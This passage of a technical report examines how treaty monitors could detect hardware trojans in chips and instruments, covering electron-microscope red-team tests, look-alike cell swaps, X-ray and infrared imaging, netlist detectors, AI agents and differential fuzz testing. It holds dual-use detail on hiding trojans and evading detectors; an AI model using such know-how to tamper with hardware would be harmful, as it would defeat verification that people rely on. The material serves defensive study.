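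The red team made ten changes at random positions in each layout, for a total of 40 among 3,410,580 cells. According to the dataset's record, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, four of the ten changes in each layout affected filler cells and six replaced a logic cell with another of the same size. The blue team did not know the changes' locations or types.

| Process node | Cells | Imaging time | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
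|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 34 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 23 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 53 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 36 hours | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. There were 517 false alarms, about one per 6,600 cells, which is few enough for a person to check by eye. Dust and debris, which affected 161 cells, caused many of them. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells. The researchers expect better images from a clean room and a microscope designed for chips.

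The software examined every cell and found all 16 additions among 3.4 million cells. A person at the microscope might overlook A2's single extra gate, as Yang and colleagues expected. An attacker who needs extra logic would therefore have great difficulty hiding it from a monitor who inspects a sample with this software.

The detection rate for replacements is harder to judge from so few cases. The blue team found all 18 replacements on the three older chips, but a method that detects only 85 per cent of them would find 18 out of 18 about one time in 20. The changes were also random, whereas an attacker would choose the ones that are hardest to see.

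### Time and equipment

The imaging times exclude chip preparation, and the comparison took only another two to five hours per chip. In *Unlocking Hardware Security*, a 2023 conference talk on the same work, Walendy, e7p and Becker note that imaging needs advanced laboratory equipment, while ordinary computers can handle the analysis. Any state that negotiates over warheads could afford both the equipment and the computers.

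Size is a greater obstacle. The part of the 28 nm chip that the team examined covers 0.96 square millimetres. At the same speed, 100 square millimetres would take one microscope around 3,700 hours, or five months. Several microscopes could share the work, but each needs its own prepared sample or a piece of the same one. Smaller features also need finer images, and halving the width of a pixel quadruples the number of pixels. A treaty instrument with a small, purpose-built chip would therefore be much easier to inspect than one with a large commercial processor.

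### Different logic, same appearance

Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the published images to find out which cells an informed attacker could swap unnoticed. They also examined whether the misses at 28 nm came from poor images, which a better microscope would fix, or from the cells themselves.

To reduce the effect of bad pictures, they took up to 50 copies of each cell type, lined up the vias and kept only those that appeared in most copies. This averaging is powerful. If each picture showed a particular via only 80 per cent of the time, the chance that a majority of 50 pictures would miss it is less than one in 50,000. They then compared every pair of cell types that had the same width but different logic, using the score

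similarity = matched vias / all vias in both cells

If two cells have 16 vias between them and 12 line up, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means every via in one cell has a counterpart in the other whose position matches to within half the chip's smallest feature spacing.

| Process node | Pairs scoring 1 | Highest score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 65 nm | 0 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
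| 40 nm | 1 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 28 nm | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Most pairs of cells are easy to tell apart, but each library has some that are not. The closest are usually a function and its inverse. In the 90 nm pair, one cell outputs a 1 when its two inputs differ and the other when they agree. In the 40 nm pair, one cell supplies a constant 1 and the other a constant 0. Four of the five pairs at 28 nm match an inverter, which reverses a signal, with a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. Dorschel and colleagues call these "invisible inversions".

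A score of 1 covers only the vias. The 40 nm pair looks the same in every respect, but some of the other pairs differ slightly outside the vias. It is unclear whether an inspector could use those differences on a single cell.

The 65 nm library has no identical pair of cells, but some swaps would still be hard to detect. Dorschel and colleagues simulated swaps by comparing real images of each cell with the reference for the cell it most resembles. For two of the ten closest pairs at 65 nm, about half of the swaps went undetected. The images of that chip have bright blemishes that software easily mistakes for vias, so image quality matters. However, image quality does not explain the 28 nm result, because cells at that node remained more alike even after averaging.

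Dorschel and colleagues expect the trend to continue at smaller nodes, where tighter packing forces cells into a more regular pattern. That is plausible, but they had only one library per node, including at 28 nm. They cite an earlier study of a 55 nm library that found no identical patterns, so the choice of library may matter as much as the node.

### Better detection, and what it still misses

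Their method also changed the test for a suspicious cell. The original software flagged a cell that looked unlike the type on its label, while the new method flags one that fits another type better. A stray blemish makes a cell look less like every type, so it is less likely to cause an alarm under the new test. The new method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed. False alarms about replaced cells fell from 136 to 30 on the 90 nm chip and from 343 to 91 at 28 nm, but rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm and from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nm, again because of the blemishes. An analyst spending ten seconds on each would need about 14 hours to clear those 5,000. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods together, since they fail for different reasons.

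The method caught every change the red team made, but it cannot reliably detect an exchange between two cell types with the same vias. The random exchanges evidently did not include such a pair. For these types, the software can only guess or flag every cell of both types, which would leave the inspector with thousands of alarms that a closer look at the same images could not resolve.

Dorschel and colleagues altered complete layouts of Ibex, a small processor core that uses the open RISC-V instruction set. Exchanging three cells in a 65 nm version and two in a 28 nm version disabled the check that keeps ordinary programs out of protected parts of the machine. They confirmed this in simulation but did not manufacture the altered chips. Images of the same quality as the published set would not have revealed the change.

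This trojan has no trigger, so the first program that tried a forbidden operation would succeed and reveal the trojan. Dorschel and colleagues say that a dormant version would need many more replaced cells. In a treaty instrument, an inverted signal on the way to the result lights would turn a fail into a pass but also a pass into a fail, so a test with a known source would expose it at once. A dormant trojan needs extra logic to recognise its trigger, which is what the microscope finds best. Performance tests and microscopy therefore each catch much of what the other misses, although an attacker might still find a way to build a trigger from exchanged cells alone.

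### Keeping the look-alikes out

The remedy is to design the chip without either cell of each identical pair, because a foundry could replace one that remained with the other. Design software can usually build the same function from other cells. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded all nine cell types involved at 28 nm, in eight variants each, their processor grew by 0.013 per cent, with penalties of 0.047 per cent in timing and 0.022 per cent in power. An attacker could still insert the excluded cells, but they would no longer look like any cell in the design.

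The cost is so low that two parties developing a chip together have little reason not to do this. They would have to survey the library once and then agree on the approach before manufacture. Dorschel and colleagues also want library makers to ensure that no two types share a via pattern, which would extend the protection to buyers of finished commercial chips.

The remedy addresses only the attacker they assumed, who replaces one library cell with another of the same width. They reason that a single employee with access to the files could do this without disturbing normal production, whereas no practical defence exists against a foundry that can change anything. Their analysis leaves out dopant-level trojans, which require a different and slower imaging technique. It also leaves out altered wiring. Pictures of the cells from behind would not show a wire rerouted several layers up, so the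 inspector would also have to strip the chip from the front, which takes longer and costs more because each layer contains several materials.

All of Dorschel and colleagues' results also depend on one set of images. Sharper images might distinguish some of the pairs that look identical in this set. Stripping the chip down to the lowest metal layer would help distinguish some of the nearly identical pairs, but not the inversions, whose contacts are in the same places.

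### X-rays

X-rays pass through the whole stack, so they can show the wiring and the cells together without anyone stripping layers. Most X-ray machines are too coarse for this. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) gives the resolution of commercial 3D X-ray tools as between 300 nanometres and 1 micrometre. The group's instrument at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reached 75 to 80 nanometres on a 130 nm chip. It imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres in just over ten hours, compared with 240 hours for their previous detector, and they estimate that two hours would have been enough. But they first thinned the chip until only six layers of circuitry and 8.6 micrometres of silicon remained.

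Synchrotrons, which are particle accelerators that produce extremely intense X-rays, can resolve much finer detail. At the Swiss Light Source, run by the Paul Scherrer Institute, researchers use these X-rays for ptychography. They move the sample through the beam in steps smaller than the beam's width and record how the X-rays scatter at each step. Because neighbouring spots overlap, a computer can reconstruct a much finer image than any X-ray lens could form. The institute reached a resolution of 15 nanometres on a computer chip in 2017 and 4 nanometres in 2024. The 2024 improvement came after the team discovered that the beam wobbled, so they took many short exposures at each spot and sorted them by the beam's position before adding them up.

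As of 2026, the record resolution for X-ray imaging of a chip still appears to be 4 nanometres. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) reports the same figure, and Fonseca and colleagues cite it as the best that synchrotrons have achieved. *Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography via generalized Wirtinger projections* (2026) describes a resolution finer than 8 nanometres, but on a test pattern.

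That resolution is enough to show individual transistors, but the 2024 sample was less than 5 micrometres across. The X-rays did negligible damage, but the team had already destroyed the chip by cutting the sample out with an ion beam. Fine resolution is also harder to achieve in large samples because, as *Extended depth-of-field X-ray tomography at 4 nm resolution* explains, the depth that stays in focus shrinks with the square of the resolution. Going from 19 nanometres to 4 makes that depth about 22 times shallower, so a thick sample needs additional computation to stay sharp throughout.

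A variant called laminography tilts the sample so that a flat chip can rotate in the beam without anyone cutting a piece out. Holler, Guizar-Sicairos and Raabe (2021), in *State-of-the-Art High-Resolution 3D X-ray Microscopy for Imaging of Integrated Circuits*, describe its use on a 16 nm chip whose silicon they polished down to 20 micrometres. They imaged an area 300 micrometres square at a resolution of 500 nanometres, then a circle 40 micrometres wide at 18.9 nanometres. The largest area they mention, imaged only in two dimensions, is 500 by 290 micrometres, about a seventh of the area Puschner and colleagues examined on their 28 nm chip.

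Scanning the 40-micrometre circle took two days. Covering the whole 28 nm chip would take about 765 such scans, or more than four years at the same rate, compared with 36 hours in the electron microscope. Newer synchrotrons are brighter and data collection is getting faster, so the scan time will fall. For now, X-rays are better suited to examining a few critical places, such as the logic that drives the result lights, than to searching the whole chip. The chip must also travel to one of a few large research centres, and someone would have to repackage it before it could go back into an instrument.

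*The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) uses laminography to show the connections inside a chip in remarkable detail. At sufficient resolution, such images would probably reveal a rerouted wire or an extra gate. The paper's headline states that no hardware trojan can hide from laminography, but a dopant-level trojan leaves every connection in place, and the claim can apply only to the parts of a chip that someone has had time to scan.

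### Infrared light and magnetic fields

Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a camera can image a chip's circuit through the back of the chip. The engineer Andrew Huang has used this to inspect chips still in their packages. It is the gentlest of these methods and needs no accelerator or vacuum chamber, but its resolution is too low to analyse individual cells, according to *Researchers Spot Silicon-Level Hardware Trojans in Chips*.

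Silicon transmits infrared light at wavelengths longer than about 1.1 micrometres, and an ordinary microscope cannot separate details much smaller than half a wavelength. The average cell on the 28 nm chip in the Bochum study is only about 0.8 micrometres across, so it would be little more than a blur. Infrared could still show whether the large blocks of a circuit are where they should be, which would help detect whether a supplier had put a different chip in the package.

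A purpose-built chip could make infrared inspection more useful. Dorschel and colleagues mention proposals to put tiny optical markers in the cells, so that each type looks different under near-infrared light, or to add features to the filler cells that improve contrast. With such markers, the monitor could check every chip, including the one it uses, instead of inferring that chip's condition from a sample destroyed during inspection. The markers would have to depend on the cell's working parts, because otherwise a foundry could put the right marker in the wrong cell.

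Magnetic imaging instead examines a chip while it runs. In *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022) laid a thin diamond on an FPGA. The glow of defects in the diamond varies with the magnetic field, so a camera could map the currents in the circuit below over an area nearly 4 millimetres wide. Software then grouped the maps without labels showing which came from altered circuits. It detected trojans whose trigger made up as little as 0.5 per cent of the logic. That share of the 28 nm chip would be more than 7,000 cells, whereas the Ibex trojan took two. The researchers also opened the package to bring the diamond close to the silicon, though they expect the method to work nearly as well on intact chips.

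### What the silicon is compared with

Both Bochum studies assume that the layout is trustworthy and that any tampering happened afterwards, at the foundry or on the way there. A host that supplied a chip and its layout could therefore include a hidden switch in both and pass this inspection. The monitor still needs either the stage-by-stage comparison that Brotz proposes or a role in the design from the start.

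The monitor also has to obtain the layout, which chip companies guard closely, but the inspection needs little of it. The published files give only the outline of each cell and an anonymous label showing which cells are of the same type, and that was enough to find 37 changes. A company might agree to release such a file because it reveals almost nothing about how the chip works. For the same reason, the monitor could confirm that the chip matched the file but could not tell from the file how the chip works.

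The reference pictures come from the chip under suspicion, so they may themselves show a substituted cell. A substituted cell stands out among thousands of copies of its type, but if the type occurs only once, that cell becomes the reference and matches itself. One type in the 40 nm chip's list of closest pairs has a single copy, as does one type at 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues advise checking rare cells by hand and note that references could come from the foundry's library files instead. Using library files helps if an outsider altered the design files on the way to the foundry, but less if the foundry itself is the suspect.

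The result applies only to the chip that the laboratory destroyed. Ashok and colleagues point out that a foundry with enough at stake could make a second set of masks and put a trojan in only some of a batch. The monitor would then again depend on the odds that random selection picks a compromised chip.

A clean result shows only that the sample matches the layout in the layers examined and at the resolution used. The layout itself could still contain a trojan. A useful inspection report would name the layers, the resolution and the version of the layout, and list the cell types that inspectors could not tell apart in the images.

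## Checking programmable logic and whole instruments without destroying them

Destructive inspection cannot be used on the instrument that will measure a warhead, because the instrument has to stay intact. It also cannot reveal a hidden switch that is already in the reference layout. Between 2016 and 2019, Sandia and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) worked on checking each stage of a design, so that the parties would have good reason to trust the reference. More recently, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of Wisconsin-Madison tested a complete instrument by randomly changing its settings and watching for changes in its response.

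### From the requirements to a finished board

Brotz begins with the requirements, a list of the functions both parties have agreed to. If the list is specific and complete, the agreement forbids any function not on it. The main example is a printed circuit board. Engineers turn the requirements into a schematic, or circuit diagram. The schematic becomes a netlist, the netlist becomes a layout, and a factory makes the board and fits its components. Inspectors check the schematic against the requirements and then each later output against the one before.

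These are functional comparisons, because at each stage the new output has a different form from its reference. An exact comparison is simpler but needs a trusted item that should be identical, such as a golden copy of a program, and the item being checked fails if a single bit differs. Brotz's slides from May 2019 combine the two types. Inspectors compare the first finished board with its layout by function, then use that board as the reference for exact comparisons with later boards. The parties therefore do the difficult functional analysis once and repeat only the easy exact comparison before each inspection.

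Many of the tools for checking treaty equipment without destroying it did not exist in 2019. Brotz lists eight types of functional comparison that such equipment might need, including source code against requirements, an FPGA's configuration file against its netlist, and a finished board against its layout. One party could instead build the whole system alone and let the other compare it directly with the requirements. Brotz expects that to be harder and to leave more uncertainty, which is a problem for a monitor whose host supplies a finished machine.

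### Measuring how well a comparison works

Brotz proposes judging each method by two rates. A positive result here means that the output matches its reference, so

sensitivity = honest outputs accepted / all honest outputs

specificity = altered outputs rejected / all altered outputs

To measure sensitivity, testers put several unaltered designs through the same process and count how many the method accepts. To measure specificity, they add or remove functions in a trusted netlist, produce a layout from the altered version and compare that layout with the original netlist. Brotz suggests that one organisation develop the equipment while another tests the inspection methods blind, an arrangement that two countries could share.

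In the Bochum experiment with electron-microscope images, the original software found 37 of 40 changed cells (92.5 per cent) and correctly passed about 99.985 per cent of unchanged cells. But each of the four chips produced at least six false alarms, so software that rejected any chip with an alarm would have rejected all four genuine chips. Treaty parties would need to agree on whether to count errors by cell or by chip, and on who clears the alarms.

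To show with 95 per cent confidence that a method catches at least 99 per cent of alterations, testers would also have to test it on 299 alterations and detect every one. Even then, the result would apply only to alterations like those tested, and an attacker would look for a different kind.

A long chain of comparisons makes false alarms on honest designs more likely. If each of five stages accepts 95 per cent of honest outputs, only 77 per cent of honest designs pass all five. Attackers have to defeat only the comparison at the stage where they make the change, and they will choose the stage with the weakest comparison.

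### The two halves of an FPGA

*Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016) compares three types of chip by their cost and by how many unneeded functions they have. A custom chip can leave out everything the instrument doesn't need, but it is very expensive to make in small numbers. A general-purpose processor is cheap but has many functions that a treaty instrument would never use. An FPGA is a compromise between the two.

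Sandia and AWE followed this with a joint report, *FPGA Authentication Methods* (2017), on how an inspector can gain confidence in equipment the host provides. According to the report, its conclusions probably also apply when the host has to certify the inspector's equipment.

Checking an FPGA means checking both its silicon and its configuration file, or bitstream. The manufacturer makes the silicon, a standard array of logic blocks and wiring. The user supplies the bitstream, which determines what each block does and how the blocks connect. Brotz's chain runs from the requirements to the bitstream, so it does not cover the silicon. A corrupted FPGA could load a correct bitstream and still falsify a result. For the silicon, the parties still need anonymous purchase, random selection and destructive inspection, as for any other commercial chip.

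Even the user's half is hard to check, because the software that converts a netlist into a bitstream usually belongs to the FPGA maker and its source code is secret. A corrupted version could add a function that isn't in any earlier file. *Approaches for FPGA Design Assurance* (2024) describes a check that uses open-source tools to turn the bitstream back into a netlist, then commercial software to test whether that netlist is equivalent to the designer's source. *Assuring Netlist-to-Bitstream Equivalence using Physical Netlist Generation and Structural Comparison* (McKendrick, Faulkner and Goeders, 2023) compares the structure of the two circuits instead. Both methods supply one of the tools that Brotz found missing.

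Undocumented functions might escape both bitstream analysis and imaging of the silicon. FPGA makers commonly include functions they do not disclose, for self-tests and prototyping, to save money, or to hide errors in the chip, according to *BRACE*, a project page from the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. French, Schmidt and Dasu (2017), in *Initial approaches for discovery of undocumented functionality in FPGAs*, probed one arithmetic block of a running Xilinx Virtex-5 and worked out what 1,136 undocumented modes did. An undocumented mode need not be malicious, but a bitstream could switch one on, and a tool based only on the published settings might misinterpret the result. Images of the silicon would not show which mode the bitstream had selected.

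Brotz and colleagues also want assurance that nobody alters the system during operation. Many FPGAs load their bitstream from a separate memory each time they power on, so finding a correct file in the laboratory does not prove what the chip is running at the inspection. A Sandia National Laboratories patent filed in 2015, *Field programmable gate array bitstream verification*, addresses this by including a small verifier circuit in the bitstream. The circuit shares a key with an external device, and each uses the key to start a sequence of values. The two sequences agree as long as the FPGA runs an approved configuration.

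The external device doesn't have to read the configuration out of the chip, so the parties could leave the readout port disabled. But the suspect chip itself produces the answer, and the keyed hash of TRIS has the same weakness. The host would also have to certify the external device and its connection.

A configured FPGA still needs an ordinary performance test, which is awkward to run when the input should come from radioactive material. In *FPGA Authentication*, Hurd and Ott (2014) replaced the source, the two neutron detectors and their amplifiers with a cheap single-board computer. It calculates what the detectors would register as a source moves past them and sends matching pulses to the FPGA. Testers can set the source's speed and path, including movements that would be difficult to arrange with a real source. They can therefore run many more tests, but like other performance tests,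 these can miss a hidden switch that the test inputs don't trigger.

### Searching a netlist for trojans

If the host designed the circuit, the monitor may have a netlist but no trusted source code to compare it with. Researchers have developed software that works without such a reference by searching the netlist for structures that resemble known trojans or seem out of place in the rest of the circuit.

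The results look good when the types of trojan are known in advance. Entrants in a 2025 contest organised by Cadence, which makes chip-design software, had to find ten types. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) gives simple rules for the structure of each type, such as a group of storage cells whose contents feed a comparison that can force a reset. On the contest's hidden test circuits that contained trojans, the rules scored an average of 2.957 out of 3, better than the top five teams and a machine-learning model that the researchers trained for comparison. Processing all 60 hidden circuits took under a minute.

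An attacker who knows the rules can build a type of trojan they do not cover. Some of the rules also use wire names to identify which wires belong to the same group. A netlist recovered from a chip would not have those names, and a dishonest host could change them.

Machine-learning detectors, which are meant to generalise to unfamiliar trojans, have had trouble with large circuits. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) trained three leading detectors on a public collection whose largest circuits have tens of thousands of gates, then tested them on seven designs with between 184,000 and 9.68 million connections. HW2VEC was already no better than chance at finding the rarest trigger conditions on the second-smallest design, and could not process the four largest. Netwise became less sensitive on those four. The best detector,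 NetVGE, was 49 to 70 per cent accurate and could highlight part of the affected region, but did not pinpoint the trigger.

The inserted trojans had realistic triggers, but their payloads passed signals through unchanged, so the test may have been somewhat unfair to detectors that rely on the payload. The test was realistic in a more important way, because a monitor would also face a circuit and a trojan unlike any in the training data.

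The same group's next detector, described in *ADVERSARIAL* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026), avoids that problem by learning only from the circuit under test. It first rewrites the netlist using only two-input AND gates and inversions, which makes repeated structures easy to recognise. A model then learns which connections are typical of the circuit, and the software ranks every node by how unusual its connections are, so that an analyst can start with the most unusual. The table shows the share of trojan nodes the analyst would find, averaged over five trojans per circuit.

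| Circuit | Nodes | Found in top 5% | Found in top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| c6288 (multiplier) | 2,457 | 98% | 100% |
| s15850 (public test circuit) | 3,557 | 5% | 10% |
| Ibex (processor core) | 14,013 | 10% | 90% |
| MOR1KX (processor) | 95,759 | 18% | 90% |
| PicoRV32 with AES96 (processor with encryption) | 9.87 million | 42% | 90% |

On s15850, the top 5 and 10 per cent of the list contain no more trojan nodes than a random selection would, although the top 20 per cent contains 31 per cent of them. The 90 per cent figure is the same for all six processor and encryption designs tested, which range from 14,000 to almost ten million nodes, and the paper does not explain why.

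Even a good ranking leaves many nodes to inspect. In the largest circuit, the top 10 per cent contains about 987,000 nodes, of which about 154, or one in 6,400, belong to the trojan. The analyst has to recognise only one of these trojan nodes to raise the alarm, but nobody could examine the whole list by hand, so the detector is useful mainly for deciding where to apply slower methods first.

Popryho and colleagues also warn that legitimate test circuitry can look like a trojan because it is rarely active, and they recommend excluding it before the search. A treaty monitor could not safely do that, because the disputed access in the ProASIC3 was among the chip's test functions.

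Attackers can use machine learning too. The 2026 survey *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* describes TrojanLoC, a detector that reads source code and scores 99 per cent on F1, a measure that combines missed trojans with false alarms. It also describes TrojanGYM, which repeatedly restructures a trojan until detectors miss it. TrojanGYM succeeded 83 per cent of the time against one common type of detector. A monitor can therefore take a detection seriously but should give little weight to a clean result from a detector that the host could have obtained and tested trojans against.

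### What AI agents add

Brotz wanted to find out what a circuit does and compare that with the requirements. Agents, which are language models that can run engineering tools on their own, bring the monitor closer to doing this. *HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a written specification and a circuit of 2,072 cells with eight deliberate defects. To pass, an agent had to write a test program that accepted the correct circuit and rejected every defective version. It also had to supply, for each defect, an input that exposed only that defect.

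OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol passed in six of nine valid runs when it had the netlist, with a median time of 25 minutes. After the researchers reworded the task, it passed in three of five. When it had only the layout, with all internal names removed, it wrote its own software to recover the netlist and passed in two of four runs, with a median time of 37 minutes. These samples are small, and the agents knew how many defects to look for, which a monitor would not know.

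With the original instructions, GPT-6.1-sol spent a third of its actions analysing the netlist. That share fell to 2 per cent with the reworded instructions, which described the circuit as a black box and asked for a reference model. The agent wrote the reference model from the specification and compared its behaviour with the circuit's in simulation. It passed about as often, but this comparison is a performance test and can miss hidden switches in the same way. A monitor would have to check how an agent reached its verdict. It would also need a model whose safety filters do not block the work, since the provider's filters stopped 7 of GPT-6.1-sol's 44 runs on these audits.

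Formal proof avoids the weakness of simulation. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) uses agents to turn an anonymous netlist back into compact, readable code. The software divides the netlist into groups of related storage cells, along with the logic that sets their next values, and a separate agent rewrites each group. A conventional program then either proves that the new version behaves identically or returns an input for which it does not. Anything unproved stays in its original form. The method succeeded for 17 of 21 combinations of model and circuit, compared with 6 when the researchers gave a model the whole netlist at once.

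Efe and colleagues present this as an attack on the secrecy of chip designs, but it would also suit a treaty monitor. The proof covers every sequence of inputs after a reset, so if the netlist contains a rare trigger, the readable code must contain it too. The monitor has to trust only the program that checks the proof, not the language model. Someone still has to read the code and notice any function that is not in the requirements, which is much easier with a few hundred lines than with thousands of unnamed gates.

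The method works only on fairly small circuits. The largest circuit the final version recovered had 4,909 gates, although an earlier version recovered one with 20,794 gates in one of two attempts. The 28 nm chip in the Bochum study has about 70 times as many cells as that. A purpose-built treaty chip could be kept small enough for the method, but a modern commercial processor is too large.

The method also failed to recover the original design when the researchers hid what each type of cell does. The anonymous layout files that chip companies might be willing to release hide the same information, so the method could not recover a chip's function from them.

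AI tools can also examine the design of an AI accelerator. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) applied an automated workflow to the module of an open-source Nvidia accelerator that receives commands and forwards them to the rest of the chip. The workflow predicted that the module did not check whether a sender had permission, then generated tests of that prediction. In simulation, the module forwarded 30 of 31 unauthorised requests to working parts of the chip, and the other went to an unused address. Hasan and colleagues do not call this a trojan or necessarily a flaw, because a surrounding chip could block such requests first. They say that simulation or formal proof must confirm anything a language model suggests.

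### Random inputs to a whole instrument

All these methods need design files, and none tests the detector, cables and software together. Fuzz testing, which programmers have used since the late 1980s, needs no knowledge of the design. It feeds a program random inputs and looks for crashes. Differential fuzz testing gives two versions of a program the same random inputs and looks for different outputs. In *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extended this to a physical instrument, whose outputs vary slightly even when nobody has tampered with it.

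In their scheme, the inspector supplies the instrument and first runs it through a secret random sequence of settings, recording the output for each. The host then takes the instrument away for certification and could tamper with it. After the joint warhead measurement, the inspector gets the instrument back and repeats the sequence. If the new outputs differ from the old ones by more than chance allows, the inspector raises an alarm. The inspector could also run the second sequence before the joint measurement, in case the tampering erases itself afterwards.

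The trusted reference is therefore the same instrument at an earlier time. This works against a host that later alters the inspector's equipment. If the host supplied the instrument with a hidden switch already in it, both sequences would come from the altered machine and would match, so the comparison would not reveal the switch.

The test instrument was a sodium iodide gamma-ray detector, a cube about 10 centimetres on each side, connected to a small Linux computer. It sorted gamma rays from a weak caesium-137 source into 1,024 energy channels. Vavrek and colleagues made 100 measurements of 30 seconds each, which takes 50 minutes. They randomly varied the amplification, the width of the electronic pulse and, in one of the two experiments, the time on the computer's clock. They compared each pair of spectra using

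χ²/ν = (1/J) Σ (pⱼ − p′ⱼ)² / (pⱼ + p′ⱼ)

where pⱼ and p′ⱼ are the counts in channel j in the first and second runs, and J is the number of channels. The value should be close to 1 if only chance separates the two spectra.

They tried two alterations, both in a software library that the measurement program used. The program's own code did not change, so a hash of that code would not have revealed either one.

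The first alteration added 10 per cent to the counts between 2 and 3 p.m., when the host expected the inspection, so that a weapon with a tenth of its material missing would appear complete. The random clock times ran from 1 to 4 p.m., and about a third fell in that hour. With an alarm threshold of 2, the altered instrument raised an alarm in 38 of the 100 measurements, and the unaltered instrument raised none. At that rate, the first alarm would come after an average of two or three measurements, or less than 90 seconds. The chance of no alarm in ten measurements is under 1 per cent.

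The second alteration added or removed counts to bring the total closer to an expected value. Changing the detector's settings changed the true total, so the alteration made large corrections. Seventy of the 100 measurements raised an alarm, but Vavrek and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 4, probably because the detector's response had drifted. Even so, the unaltered instrument gave one false alarm, on its first measurement, perhaps because the detector had just started up.

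Drift could be a much bigger problem in practice because the amplification of this type of detector changes with temperature. The researchers ran both sequences in the same place within a few hours, but an inspector might have to compare measurements made weeks apart in different countries. Vavrek and colleagues suggest using a more stable detector material, such as cadmium zinc telluride.

### Whether a rare trigger would escape

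The alterations were easy to trigger, and the testers varied the quantities that triggered them. If a trigger responds to a fraction f of the random settings, the chance that none of N measurements activates it is (1 − f)ᴺ. In the clock experiment, f was about one third. If the inspector had instead chosen times at random from a whole year, a trigger lasting one hour would have had a 1.1 per cent chance of firing in 100 measurements. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 26,000 measurements, or nine days of continuous running.

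An inspector can improve these odds considerably by focusing the random tests on the settings that the inspection will use. For example, a time-based trigger has to fire during the inspection, and the inspector knows when that is, so he or she can concentrate the random times on that hour.

Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that no number of measurements with caesium would reveal an alteration that activates only when the instrument detects weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. They suggest using standard uranium and plutonium sources, which are harder to transport and handle. Even those might not reveal an alteration triggered by something more specific, such as the spectrum of one type of warhead or of a dummy prepared for the purpose.

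Vavrek and colleagues did not test their method on an altered chip. In principle, it can detect tampering in hardware as well as software because it relies only on the instrument's output, but a foundry could choose a trigger that occurs far less often than a particular hour of the day. Fuzz testing is better suited to detecting crude or hurried tampering by a host that has the instrument for a few weeks.

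The test is also least useful for the instruments that need it most. An information barrier may release between one and six bits, which leaves little to compare, and systems such as TRIS deliberately have few adjustable settings. Inspectors could run the test in an open mode that shows the full spectrum, provided the measuring computer cannot detect which mode it is in. If the parties have made several copies for random selection, they could also run a different random sequence on each copy at the same time, which would cover more settings without lengthening the inspection.

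## The US trusted foundry programme

A foundry can build in a trojan with a trigger so rare that tests of the finished instrument are unlikely to set it off. Through its trusted foundry programme, the US Department of Defense has tried to prevent such alterations by choosing and supervising the companies that make its chips. The programme has to satisfy only one party, which makes it an easier case than a treaty, but it has still had problems.

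### From a government plant to IBM

The NSA had its own chip plant, which dated from 1990 and was run by the American company National Semiconductor (Blessing, 2025, *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*). By the early 2000s the plant was obsolete, and keeping it near the state of the art was prohibitively expensive. Meanwhile, commercial chip-making was moving abroad. In October 2003, Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy to secure trusted chips. The Department of Defense and the NSA set up the trusted foundry programme in 2004, with IBM as the only foundry.

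The Defense Science Board's *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), a report by a panel of outside advisers, makes the case for the programme at length. By then, most leading-edge foundries were outside the United States and under foreign control, except IBM's and possibly those of Texas Instruments. The panel feared that a foreign plant could expose classified designs, add trojans, or shorten a chip's life by slightly changing the manufacturing process or the spacing of the wires. The Pentagon accounted for only 1 to 2 per cent of world chip demand, so it had little commercial influence over where companies built their plants.

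The panel held that nobody can add trust to a chip after fabrication, because neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering reliably detects an alteration. This is still true of electrical testing, but the panel's view of reverse engineering now looks too pessimistic, given the Bochum team's results with an electron microscope.

IBM's contract lasted up to ten years on "take-or-pay" terms. The government paid each year for a fixed amount of access to the plant and lost whatever it did not use. IBM agreed to give two years' notice before retiring a manufacturing process, so that weapons programmes could place a last order. The government cleared the employees who handled its chips, up to Secret, and a more automated plant needed fewer cleared employees. The panel considered the contract a good start but a temporary measure.

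### What accreditation checks

In 2007, the programme expanded beyond foundries to include firms that design, assemble, test and package chips. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, began accrediting them. Accreditation allows a firm to bid for government work but does not guarantee any.

According to DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program*, "trusted" refers to confidence gained by assessing the people and processes behind a chip. A trusted source must keep an assured chain of custody, face no reasonable threat to its supply, prevent tampering, and protect chips from reverse engineering. DMEA accredits each service separately, including design, mask-making, fabrication, and brokerage. A plant that handles classified work also needs a security clearance, for which the government examines foreign ownership.

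DMEA's list had 193 accredited services in October 2023. Chen and Shen, in *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms*, report 83 firms on a list from about September 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable because one firm can offer several services.

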